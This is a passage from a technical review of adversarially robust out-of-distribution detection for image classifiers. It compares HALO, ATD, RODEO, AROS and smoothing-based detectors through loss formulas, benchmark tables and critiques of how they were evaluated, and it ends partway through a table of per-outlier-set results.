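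$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log f_y(x)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image. The second term penalises the largest change in the output probabilities that an attack can cause. It measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this stability matters compared with accuracy on clean images.

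For example, suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for one other class, and an attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The classification loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. A more cautious network gives 0.6 and 0.4 with or without the attack, so its classification loss is 0.51 and its divergence is zero. With $\beta=1$, the confident network has the lower total loss, 0.33 compared with 0.51. With $\beta=6$, the confident network's total rises to 1.46, so training favours the cautious network, whose total is still 0.51. This caution hurts detection, because a detector recognises ID images by the network's confidence in them.

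Standard adversarial training and ALOE compute the classification loss only on the attacked image. TRADES keeps a separate term for the clean image, so users can adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Its second term does not use the correct class $y$, so it can also be applied to outliers, which have no correct class.

### The helper term

In *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli traced part of the lost accuracy to excess margin. Along certain directions, adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the images than robustness requires. The boundary then extends into the regions of neighbouring classes, and the network misclassifies clean images that lie there.

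Their method, HAT, counters this with additional, wrongly labelled examples. If $\delta$ is the change that an attack within the radius makes to an image $x$, the helper example and its label are

$$\tilde{x}=x+2\delta,\qquad \tilde{y}=\arg\max_c f^{\text{std}}_c(x+\delta)$$

where $f^{\text{std}}$ is an ordinary network trained without attacks. Suppose an attack on a picture of a truck makes the ordinary network answer "automobile". HAT doubles the change and trains the robust network to answer "automobile" there. The TRADES terms still require a steady answer up to 8/255, but the helper term tells the network that the answer may change by 16/255.

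Results in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) also suggest that excess margin lowers clean accuracy. The paper reports results for ReBAT, a recent method, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without a stronger training attack, whose radius grows to 10/255 partway through training. The stronger attack lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

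### The HALO loss

Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapt TRADES to detection by replacing the classifier with a detector that flags an image when the entropy of the network's output exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An outlier is a natural error if the detector misses it without an attack, and a boundary error if the detector flags it but an attack could make the detector miss it.

With an exponential loss, the natural-error term for an outlier $x'$ is $e^{\tau-H(f(x'))}$, which falls as the entropy rises. Because $\mathrm{KL}(f(x'),\mathcal{U})=\log K-H(f(x'))$, raising the entropy moves the output closer to uniform. Minimizing this term is therefore a form of outlier exposure.

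The boundary-error term should keep the entropy of the output steady under attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead reuse the divergence from TRADES, which is stricter because it keeps the whole output steady. For example, an attack that changes two class probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the entropy unchanged but gives a divergence of 1.76. They present the substitution as a heuristic that works well in practice, so the theory behind TRADES motivates HALO's loss but does not guarantee its results.

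The complete loss has three terms for ID images and two for outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\Big[-\log f_y(x)+\beta_1\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)-\gamma\log f_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x})\Big]$$

$$+\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),\mathcal{U}\big)+\beta_2\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x'+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

1. The classification loss on clean ID images maintains accuracy. It also makes the network confident on them, so HALO needs no separate detection term for ID images.
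2. The ID stability term, with weight $\beta_1$, limits how far an attack can change the output for an ID image. It protects the predicted class and also stops an attacker from making the image look like an outlier.
3. The helper term, with weight $\gamma$, limits the excess margin around ID images.
4. The outlier term pushes the output for clean outliers towards uniform.
5. The outlier stability term, with weight $\beta_2$, keeps the output close to uniform when an attack tries to raise the network's confidence.

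The weight $\eta$ multiplies both outlier terms. The defaults are $\eta=2$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta_1=\beta_2=3$, so the outlier stability term has a total weight of 6. Removing the outlier terms gives HAT, and removing the helper term as well gives TRADES. Keeping only the first and fourth terms gives ordinary outlier exposure.

The same stability term works against two different attacks because clean outputs differ between ID images and outliers. Training makes the clean output on an ID image confident, so the attack that changes it most flattens it. The clean output on an outlier is nearly flat, so the most damaging attack makes it confident.

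### Which terms reduce the cost

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained versions of HALO with terms removed or added. They chose the weights so that most versions had about 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and could be compared at nearly equal classification robustness. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the AUROCs are also averaged over the six outlier sets.

| Training | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Accuracy, clean / attacked (%) | AUROC, clean / both attacked (%) |
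|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | – | 80.57 / 47.98 | 71.94 / 46.26 |
| HAT | 3 | 0.5 | 83.64 / 47.62 | 76.34 / 43.73 |
| HALO without helper term | 6 | – | 83.40 / 47.10 | 90.21 / 58.83 |
| HALO | 3 | 0.5 | 84.22 / 47.55 | 92.04 / 60.41 |
| HALO with an extra helper term for outliers | 3 | 0.5 | 83.85 / 42.84 | 90.89 / 51.13 |

TRADES and HAT both have a robust error of about 52%, but less of HAT's is natural error. TRADES has a natural error of 19.4% and a boundary error of 32.6%, while HAT has 16.4% and 36.0%. HAT's clean accuracy is therefore 3 points higher, and its robust accuracy is only about 0.4 points lower.

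Most of HALO's improvement in detection comes from the outlier terms. Adding them to TRADES, with $\beta$ still at 6, raised clean AUROC by 18.3 points and two-sided AUROC by 12.6. It also raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.9. Adding the helper term and halving $\beta$ then raised clean AUROC by another 1.8 points, two-sided AUROC by 1.6 and accuracy by 0.8. Because these two changes were made together, the further gains cannot be attributed to the helper term alone.

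Lyons Keenan and colleagues justify the helper term by citing Vaze and colleagues' finding that more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors, so a gain in clean accuracy might also improve detection. The step from TRADES to HAT fits this idea, raising accuracy by 3.1 points and clean AUROC by 4.4. But HALO without the helper term has a clean AUROC 13.9 points higher than HAT's, even though it is no more accurate. Learning from outliers matters much more here than accuracy does.

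Adding a helper term for outliers made nearly all results worse, including a 9-point drop in two-sided AUROC. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that the training outliers may differ from the test outliers, whereas ID training and test images are alike. The extra margin around training outliers may then help the network recognise outliers it has never seen.

HALO without the helper term attacks the same two kinds of image as ALOE, but its clean AUROC is about 14 points higher. The separate terms for clean images probably explain much of this difference. HALO's heavier weight on outliers (2.0, while ALOE originally used 0.5) could also contribute, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

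### Moving along the trade-off

Changing HALO's weights shifts the balance between clean performance and robustness. In the sweeps, Lyons Keenan and colleagues changed one weight at a time and averaged three runs per setting.

- A lower $\beta$ gave higher clean accuracy and higher clean AUROC, but a lower AUROC when both kinds of image were attacked. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 improved two-sided AUROC but lowered AUROC when only ID images or only outliers were attacked, probably because clean AUROC had already fallen.
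- A higher $\eta$ gave a higher AUROC with and without attacks, and slightly lower accuracy with and without attacks.
- Changes in $\gamma$ had no clear pattern, though 0.5 gave the best robust AUROC and accuracy.

Users who expect attacks to be rare can therefore choose a low $\beta$ and give up less clean performance, and those who care more about rejecting outliers than about classification accuracy can raise $\eta$.

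Setting $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ separately made less difference. The best setting for attacks on ID images ($\beta_1=3$, $\beta_2=2$) had an average AUROC of 77.99% under those attacks, compared with 77.58% when both weights were 3. The best setting for attacks on outliers ($\beta_1=2$, $\beta_2=5$) reached 80.73%, compared with 80.14%. More extreme ratios reduced both kinds of robustness.

The choice of detection score affects clean detection performance, even without retraining. The same HALO network had an average clean AUROC of 91.1% with GEN, 89.9% with maximum softmax probability and 83.2% with RMDS, which measures distances between internal features. Under the two-sided attack, GEN was also slightly better than maximum softmax probability, at 62.7% compared with 61.8%.

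These results suggest that robustness does not require a fixed loss of clean AUROC. ALOE lost 20.1 points in this setup, while HALO lost 5.4 and scored 26 points higher than ALOE under the two-sided attack. Robustness at 8/255 on these image sets therefore requires a loss of at most 5.4 points. The loss also depends on the ID set. With German traffic signs as the ID set and Textures as the outliers, HALO's clean AUROC was 99.75%, a point higher than that of outlier exposure, and its AUROC under the two-sided attack was 94.25%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, no method exceeded 50% under that attack.

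### The missing accuracy baseline

HALO's drop in accuracy is harder to estimate than its drop in AUROC, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no accuracy for outlier exposure, ATOM, ALOE, OSAD or ATD. The ResNet-18 that Meinke and colleagues trained with outlier exposure on OpenImages reached 94.9%, 10.7 points above HALO's 84.2%. The outliers and schedules differ, so this is only a rough estimate, but the gap is so wide that those differences probably don't explain all of it. HALO may well lose about twice as much accuracy as clean AUROC.

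The loss does not seem to come from poor training. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a ResNet-18 trained with HAT at 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% under AutoAttack. The HAT network of Lyons Keenan and colleagues was only 1.3 points lower on clean images and 1.5 points lower under attack. Newer methods have not eliminated the loss either. The best trade-off in the 2025 results that include ReBAT was 82.6% clean accuracy and 51.0% under AutoAttack, on a similar network.

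### How far to trust the comparison

The HALO paper introduces both the method and this comparison, and its training schedule comes from HAT, the method that HALO extends. The paper reports sweeps only for HALO, measured on the same six outlier sets as the final results. A setting that suits these sets would make HALO look better than it would on new ones.

ALOE may have been at a disadvantage, because its average clean AUROC was nearly 8 points higher when Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it at the same radius. They tested on different outliers, but a better-tuned ALOE might still lose noticeably less than 20 points.

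The outlier-exposure baseline's detection scores may be inflated by its training outliers. It separated TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.97%, although TinyImageNet is supposed to contain near outliers. The training outliers, TIN597, are also small ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to recognise the look of such images rather than their content. Compared with a baseline without this advantage, every robust method would show a smaller loss in clean detection.

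Chance matters less for the overall ranking. HALO's average clean AUROC was 91.1% in the main comparison and 92.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Using the three-run figure would reduce the drop in clean AUROC from 5.4 to 4.5 points. HALO's two-sided AUROC was 61.8% in the main comparison and 60.4% over three runs. These differences are small compared with HALO's lead over ALOE.

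HALO's robustness held up in several further tests. Increasing the two-sided attack from 5 to 120 steps lowered its average AUROC only from 63.1% to 61.8%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried attacks that do not use HALO's gradients. On CIFAR-100 outliers, with maximum softmax probability as the score, two-sided AUROC was 45.5% under ordinary PGD, 68.6% under Square Attack and 69.2% under attacks designed for ATD. PGD, which uses HALO's gradients, lowered AUROC the most, so HALO's robustness probably isn't due to misleading gradients. But nobody seems to have tested HALO with the combination of attacks that broke ATOM.

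No independent group seems to have retested HALO yet. Later work still uses the older methods as baselines. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares its method, SaGD, with ATD, ATOM and ACET. SaGD needs no training outliers, and on clean images its FPR95 was 5.0 points lower than ATD's with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 12.2 points lower with CIFAR-100. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses the same six outlier sets for CIFAR-10 but focuses on detectors that work with already trained networks. HALO would be easy to retest, since its code is public and training takes about 75 minutes on one H100 GPU.

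## ATD, RODEO, AROS and smoothing: pretrained networks and synthetic outliers

HALO trains one network for both detection and robustness, using a fixed collection of photographs as training outliers. ATD gets much of its robustness from a classifier already trained against attacks. RODEO generates training outliers tailored to each ID set, and AROS generates them as internal features instead of images.

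In the closest comparisons available on CIFAR images, adding attacks to training lowered clean AUROC by 0.4 points for ATD, by 5 to 10 points for RODEO and by up to 2 points for AROS. The ATD and AROS figures need caution because ATD's excludes the loss from its underlying robust classifier, and AROS may be less robust than reported. Smoothing needs no adversarial training, but the detector must work on noisy images and run many times for each decision.

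### ATD: a discriminator on robust features

ATD removes the last layer of a classifier trained with HAT and uses the rest, $\phi$, to turn images into features. A small discriminator $\mathcal{D}$ estimates the probability that these features come from an ID image. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into artificial features and learns to make the discriminator accept them as ID:

$$\min_G\max_{\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\log\min_{\delta}\mathcal{D}(\phi(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}\mathcal{D}(\phi(x'+\delta))\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-\mathcal{D}(G(z)))\big]$$

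The first term trains the discriminator to accept attacked ID images, and the second trains it to reject attacked outliers, which are photographs of food. Both attacks alter pixels, so they can affect the discriminator only through the robust features. The third term trains the discriminator to reject the generator's features, which are more varied than the food photographs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not attack these features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator and its features keep changing during training. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and used SVHN to choose the best discriminator from the training run.

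The table shows their AUROCs at 8/255, averaged over eight outlier sets. OpenGAN is an earlier discriminator trained without attacks and applied here to features. The vision transformer is a large pretrained network whose score measures distances between features. HAT is the strongest competing robust method. Its score is OpenMax for CIFAR-10 and feature distances for CIFAR-100.

| ID set | Method | Clean (%) | ID images attacked (%) | Outliers attacked (%) | Both attacked (%) |
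|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenGAN | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenGAN | 95.8 | 19.8 | 32.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 95.1 | 5.3 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 81.0 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 87.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

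ATD's clean AUROC is 2.8 points below OpenGAN's on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 points below on CIFAR-100. OpenGAN's figures may be slightly too high, because its developers' test procedure lets information leak between images in the same batch. The attack on ATD was stronger than the one on HAT, with 100 steps instead of ten. AutoAttack lowered ATD's two-sided AUROC by less than a point more than the 100-step attack did on either ID set.

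Neither non-robust detector has ATD's architecture and training, but one ablation comes closer to a matched comparison. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues kept the robust features but trained the discriminator without attacks, clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.7% and two-sided AUROC was 51.1%. Adding the attacks lowered clean AUROC by 0.4 points and raised two-sided AUROC by 18.2. When they replaced the robust features with those of an ordinary classifier, two-sided AUROC fell to 2.9%. The discriminator can therefore become robust with little loss of clean AUROC only because the features it uses are already robust.

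Making these networks robust lowers their accuracy. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ATD's classifier only on attacked images: 84.7% when the attack targets the detector and 62.2% when it targets the classifier. Its clean accuracy is probably a little above 84.7%, about ten points below an ordinary ResNet-18's.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not state what data their HAT classifier was trained on. Its 62.2% accuracy under PGD is far above the 47.6% that the HAT network of Lyons Keenan and colleagues reached under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is stronger, but a gap this wide suggests that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a larger network or additional training data. In the HALO comparison, which used a ResNet-18, ATD averaged only 88.0% on clean images and 48.9% under the two-sided attack, although the outlier sets also differed.

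### RODEO: outliers made from the ID images

ATD and ALOE both depend on a fixed set of training outliers. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, tested how much this matters by replacing the outliers in both methods with house numbers, handwritten digits or pure noise. Both became much worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. RODEO instead makes outliers that stay close to the ID images but show something else:

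1. Find words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and discard those that are too close. Add descriptions of damaged objects, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to an ID image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in small steps. At each step, steer the image towards one of the descriptions. The amount of noise varies at random, so some images change only slightly and others a great deal.
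3. Discard any result that still fits the original class name too well, as judged by CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text.
4. Train a classifier with an additional outlier class on the ID images and the generated outliers, attacking both with ten PGD steps. The output for the additional class is the detection score.

The robustness comes from ordinary adversarial training in the last step. The generated images determine where the network learns to be robust.

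Mirzaei and colleagues support training on outliers close to the ID data with a theorem about normal distributions. Suppose ID points lie around 0 on a line and test outliers around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any point by 0.5. If the training outliers also lie around 3, the best boundary is at 1.5, and the detector misclassifies 16% of each group under attack. If the training outliers lie around 5, the boundary moves to 2.5. Errors on ID points under attack fall to 2%, but errors on test outliers rise to 50%, for an average of 26%. Without an attack, the average error rises from 7% to 16%.

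However, this argument concerns a fixed threshold and does not explain differences in AUROC, because moving the boundary does not change the order of the points. Their second theorem, on variety, is more relevant. If all the training outliers lie on one side of the ID data, a linear detector gives outliers on the opposite side the most ID-like scores.

#### Clean and attacked detection

The main test of RODEO is novelty detection, in which one class of a dataset is ID and its other classes are outliers. The attack is two-sided, with a radius of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. Averaged over 11 datasets, RODEO had a clean AUROC of 83.7% and an attacked AUROC of 63.5%. EXOE, a non-robust detector based on CLIP, had 86.5% clean and 0.3% under attack. The best competing robust detector, PrincipaLS, had 68.4% and 31.7%. AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it changed RODEO's attacked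 average by less than one percentage point.

Mirzaei and colleagues consider a slight loss of clean performance acceptable where robustness is crucial. But RODEO's 2.8-point gap to EXOE is small only because it is an average over very different datasets. EXOE led by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10, 18.2 on CIFAR-100 and 12.0 on a set of 30 ImageNet classes. RODEO recovered most of that deficit on house numbers and several medical datasets, where CLIP's training on everyday photographs is less useful. Another non-robust detector, Transformaly, had a higher clean average than EXOE, at 90.1%.

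Mirzaei and colleagues also trained RODEO without attacks, which gives a proper measure of how much clean performance it loses to adversarial training. In the table, "one class" means novelty detection, and "split classes" means that a random 60% of a dataset's classes are ID and the rest are outliers. When trained without attacks, RODEO had a two-sided AUROC of 0.0% in every row.

| Task | Clean AUROC, trained without attacks (%) | Clean AUROC, trained with attacks (%) | Two-sided AUROC, trained with attacks (%) |
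|---|---|---|---|
| One class, CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 87.4 | 70.2 |
| One class, CIFAR-100 | 86.6 | 79.6 | 61.3 |
| One class, MNIST | 98.4 | 99.4 | 94.6 |
| One class, head CT scans | 96.1 | 87.3 | 68.6 |
| One class, Covid-19 images | 89.2 | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Split classes, CIFAR-10 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 62.7 |
| Split classes, CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 64.1 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 75.6 | 37.8 |
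| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 71.2 | 61.5 | 29.0 |

Training with attacks lowered clean AUROC by between 4.7 and 9.7 points on CIFAR and by about 9 or 10 on the two medical sets. Only MNIST improved. The last two rows show the worst trade-off, because the network lost 7.4 and 9.7 points and still did worse than chance under attack. So adversarial training can still reduce clean AUROC when the training outliers are designed to lie near the ID set, at least on near outliers.

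#### What the generated outliers add

On CIFAR, the generated outliers did no better than ordinary photographs. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained with ImageNet images as outliers instead, one-class CIFAR-10 had a clean AUROC of 87.3% and an attacked AUROC of 69.3%, practically the same as with generated outliers. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet outliers gave the same clean AUROC and an attacked AUROC 3 points higher.

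The gains came on datasets that look nothing like ImageNet. On head CT scans, generated outliers raised clean AUROC from 61.8% to 87.3% and AUROC under attack from 1.3% to 68.6%. On MNIST, they raised clean AUROC from 90.0% to 99.4% and AUROC under attack from 42.8% to 94.6%. On such datasets, poorly chosen training outliers harm clean detection more than adversarial training does.

RODEO also compares better with ATD than the published averages suggest. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Mirzaei and colleagues report average AUROCs of 93.2% clean and 69.5% under attack for RODEO, and 94.3% and 69.1% for ATD. But only RODEO's averages include CIFAR-100 as a ninth outlier set. Over the same nine sets, ATD averages 92.9% and 64.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, RODEO averages 88.1% and 64.7% and ATD 84.3% and 49.0% when both are averaged over the same outlier sets. A non-robust vision transformer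 had clean AUROCs of 99.5% and 95.1% on the two ID sets and 0.0% under attack on both.

RODEO's generator gives it a data advantage over ALOE and ATD. Its diffusion model and its version of CLIP were trained on 67 million images, and the method needs the names of the ID classes as well as their images. EXOE has an even larger advantage because its CLIP network was trained on 400 million images. Comparing RODEO trained with and without attacks avoids this problem, since both versions use the same generator. Mirzaei and colleagues report no classification accuracy, so the table covers only the detection cost.

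### AROS: pulling features back to a stable point

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) presents AROS, a method that uses no outlier images. AROS starts with a classifier adversarially trained on ID images and keeps its internal features, or embeddings. It fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of each class and samples artificial outliers from the unlikely outer regions. Additional layers then learn to separate the ID embeddings from these outliers in a way that should cancel small disturbances.

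These layers form a neural ordinary differential equation. Instead of transforming the embedding once, they move it continuously for a fixed time:

$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt}=h(z(t))$$

Here $z(0)$ is the embedding and $h$ is a learned function. A point where $h$ is zero is an equilibrium, because an embedding that starts there stays there. Near an equilibrium, a small deviation $u$ approximately follows $du/dt=Au$, where the matrix $A$ contains the derivatives of $h$ at that point. The deviation dies away if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, which is Lyapunov's stability condition. A simple way to ensure this is to make each diagonal entry negative and larger in size than the sum of the sizes of the other entries in its row. For example,

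$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0.5\\0.5&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of −1.5 and −2.5. AROS runs its equation for five units of time, after which a deviation under this matrix would have shrunk to less than 0.1% of its original size.

The training loss pushes the ID embeddings and the synthetic outliers towards such equilibria. A final layer with perpendicular weight vectors keeps the two groups' equilibria apart, and its output is the detection score.

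The theory does not provide a certificate like those of GOOD and ProoD. The loss encourages stability at the training points but does not enforce it at test points. The theorem also covers only small deviations in the embedding, and the first network may turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in the embedding.

#### The reported results

The table compares AROS with an ordinary classifier, an adversarially trained one and RODEO, which has the best average of the other robust methods. Both classifiers use distances between features as the score. Each cell gives clean AUROC first, then AUROC under a two-sided PGD attack with 1,000 steps at 8/255.

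| ID set | Outliers | Ordinary classifier (%) | Adversarially trained classifier (%) | RODEO (%) | AROS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5 / 4.3 | 81.4 / 25.6 | 75.6 / 37.8 | 88.2 / 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1 / 0.6 | 88.2 / 27.5 | 83.0 / 38.2 | 93.0 / 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.0 / 1.9 | 71.8 / 15.0 | 61.5 / 29.0 | 74.3 / 67.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4 / 0.6 | 81.5 / 19.7 | 76.9 / 31.4 | 81.5 / 70.6 |

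On near outliers, AROS loses less than a point of clean AUROC relative to the ordinary classifier. On house numbers, it loses 6.1 points with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 16.9 with CIFAR-100. The best non-robust detector in the study, DHM, had a clean average of 93.4% over 15 pairs of ID and outlier sets, compared with 82.0% for AROS. Under attack, DHM's average was 1.6%, compared with 74.0% for AROS.

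Mirzaei and Mathis also replaced the adversarially trained backbone, the network that produces the embeddings, with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, clean AUROC was 90.1% with the ordinary backbone and 88.2% with the robust one. In the other three rows of the table, the robust backbone lowered clean AUROC by 0.5 to 0.9 points. On ImageNet, it lowered clean AUROC by 3.6 points against Textures and 0.3 points against photographs of plants and animals. These comparisons isolate the effect of adversarially training the backbone, because both versions keep the other layers.

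AROS has the advantage of a large backbone, a WideResNet with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width, which is far larger than the ResNet-18 used to test HALO. It has no advantage in training data, because the backbone is trained only on ID images. If the backbone also classifies the images, users must accept the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier as well.

AROS outperformed DHM on images with ordinary defects such as blur, fog and sensor noise. Across 15 kinds of corruption, AROS averaged an AUROC of 81.8% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and DHM averaged 72.2%, although DHM separated the clean versions of these sets perfectly. A detector that does somewhat worse on clean test images may therefore do better on the imperfect images a deployed system receives.

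#### Reasons for doubt

AROS is far more robust on near outliers than any other method reported at this radius. Under a two-sided attack on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 80.1%, while HALO's was 45.5%. Nearly all of the difference seems to come from the stability loss. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced it with an ordinary classification loss and kept the robust backbone, AUROC under attack was only 17.6%.

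The result with the ordinary backbone is harder to believe. That version still had an AUROC of 56.7% under attack, although its backbone was not adversarially trained. The stabilising layers receive only the embedding, so if an attacker can give an outlier the same embedding as an ID image, no later layer can tell them apart, however stable it is. Ordinary networks are usually easy to manipulate in this way. When ATD took its features from one, its two-sided AUROC fell to 2.9%.

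More likely, PGD could not find the most harmful changes. Layers that shrink a disturbance to a tiny fraction of its size shrink the gradient too. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient is still usable in principle, but rounding errors can make the sign unreliable. Meinke and colleagues had found a related weakness in the tests of ATOM.

The complete method scored 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under the adaptive version. AutoAttack normally includes the gradient-free Square Attack, so these results count against the explanation. They are not conclusive, because random search is a weak substitute for a good gradient. An attack that ignores the later layers and moves an outlier's embedding directly towards that of an ID image would be a more demanding test.

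The comparison with rivals also has errors or unexplained changes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the figures for ALOE and ATD on two sets of scenes, LSUN and iSUN, match those for CIFAR-10 exactly. For RODEO, Mirzaei and Mathis list attacked AUROCs of 63.1% and 65.6% on these sets, but Mirzaei and colleagues had reported 83.1% and 75.6%, with the same clean values. With the original figures, RODEO would be more robust than AROS on both sets. This does not affect AROS's lead on near outliers, which is much larger.

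### Smoothing the score instead of retraining

ATD, RODEO and AROS all rely on adversarial training at some stage. Stoica and colleagues avoid it by smoothing the detection score. The detector makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the median of their scores:

$$\tilde{s}(x)=\operatorname*{median}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\;s(x+\eta)$$

Here $s$ is the original score, $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation for each pixel value. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by much less than the cloud's width. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the median score cannot move far.

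This gives a guarantee for any network. If an attacker's change has a Euclidean length of at most $r$, the new median must lie between the scores at percentiles $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the original noisy copies, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. When $r$ equals $\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. For example, if the noisy copies of an outlier have a median score of 0.3 and an 84th percentile of 0.4, no change of length $\sigma$ can raise the smoothed score above 0.4.

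#### The noise level as a clean cost

Wider noise gives a stronger guarantee but hides more of the image. For a CIFAR image, changing every pixel value by 0.01 gives a Euclidean length of 0.55. With a noise level of 0.25, the guarantee at this length depends on the 98.7th percentile of the scores. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. At the same noise level, the guarantee would then depend on a score exceeded by fewer than one in 500 billion noisy copies. For it to depend on the 84th percentile instead, the noise level would have to be 1.74. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so this much noise would make the image unrecognisable.

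Smoothing therefore suits small Euclidean radii and cannot give a useful guarantee at 8/255 on CIFAR. It may still resist actual attacks at that radius, but a fair test has to average the attack's gradients over many noisy copies of the image, because the gradient for a single copy is a poor guide to the median.

Tests by Mirzaei and Mathis show why noise can lower clean AUROC. They added Gaussian noise from a standard corruption benchmark to both ID images and outliers, without an attack. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC of CSI, a detector trained without attacks, fell from 92.2% to 54.7%, and DHM's fell from 100.0% to 57.7%. These scores come from single noisy images. Taking the median score over many noisy copies would remove some of the random variation, but it could not restore the details that the noise hides or correct a network that generally responds wrongly to noisy images.

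Training the network on noisy images would help, but smoothing would then require changing the detector, and the training could itself reduce clean performance. Without that training, the user has to choose a noise level low enough that the detector still works. At $\sigma=0$, smoothing returns the original detector, with its full clean AUROC and no protection. The noise level thus has much the same role as the attack radius in adversarial training, except that a user can change it after training.

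#### Denoising and computing time

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) combines smoothing with a diffusion model, which removes the added noise before the image reaches the classifier. The classifier then receives images close to those it was trained on, so its accuracy should fall less than with noise alone.

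Detection is harder for this approach than classification. The denoiser uses what it learned in training to fill in what the noise has hidden. If it was trained only on ID images, it may reconstruct a noisy outlier as something closer to the ID classes, which would make the outlier harder to detect even without an attack. Training it on a wider range of images should reduce this effect, but would bring in data that an ordinary baseline had not seen. RODEO depends on the same property of diffusion models, since it adds noise to an ID image and uses the model to turn it into something else.

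Robustness also takes extra computing time. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation, but the finished detector needs only one pass per image. A smoothed detector needs one pass for every noisy copy. To put an upper bound on the 98.7th percentile of the scores with 99.9% confidence, it needs more than 500 copies, even if it uses the highest score as the bound. Denoising adds at least one pass through the diffusion model for each copy. ProoD's interval bounds, which cover only its small discriminator, take far less computing time.

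## Near outliers, far outliers and the choice of benchmark

Robust detectors usually score lowest on near outliers, which share features with the ID classes. Compared with the baseline, however, they often lose as much or more on far outliers, so results for individual outlier sets only partly support the expectation that robust training harms near-outlier detection most. The size of the loss also depends on which outliers the baseline trained on. Some baselines may get near-perfect scores by detecting traces of image resizing, which a robust detector cannot rely on.

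### Losses by outlier set

The table gives the clean AUROCs that Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured on each of their six outlier sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The brackets show the difference in points from the outlier exposure baseline. ATD has a different structure from the baseline, so its losses are not strict clean costs.

| Test outliers | Outlier exposure (%) | ALOE (%) | ATD (%) | HALO (%) |
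|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 90.63 | 73.78 (−16.9) | 80.11 (−10.5) | 83.44 (−7.2) |
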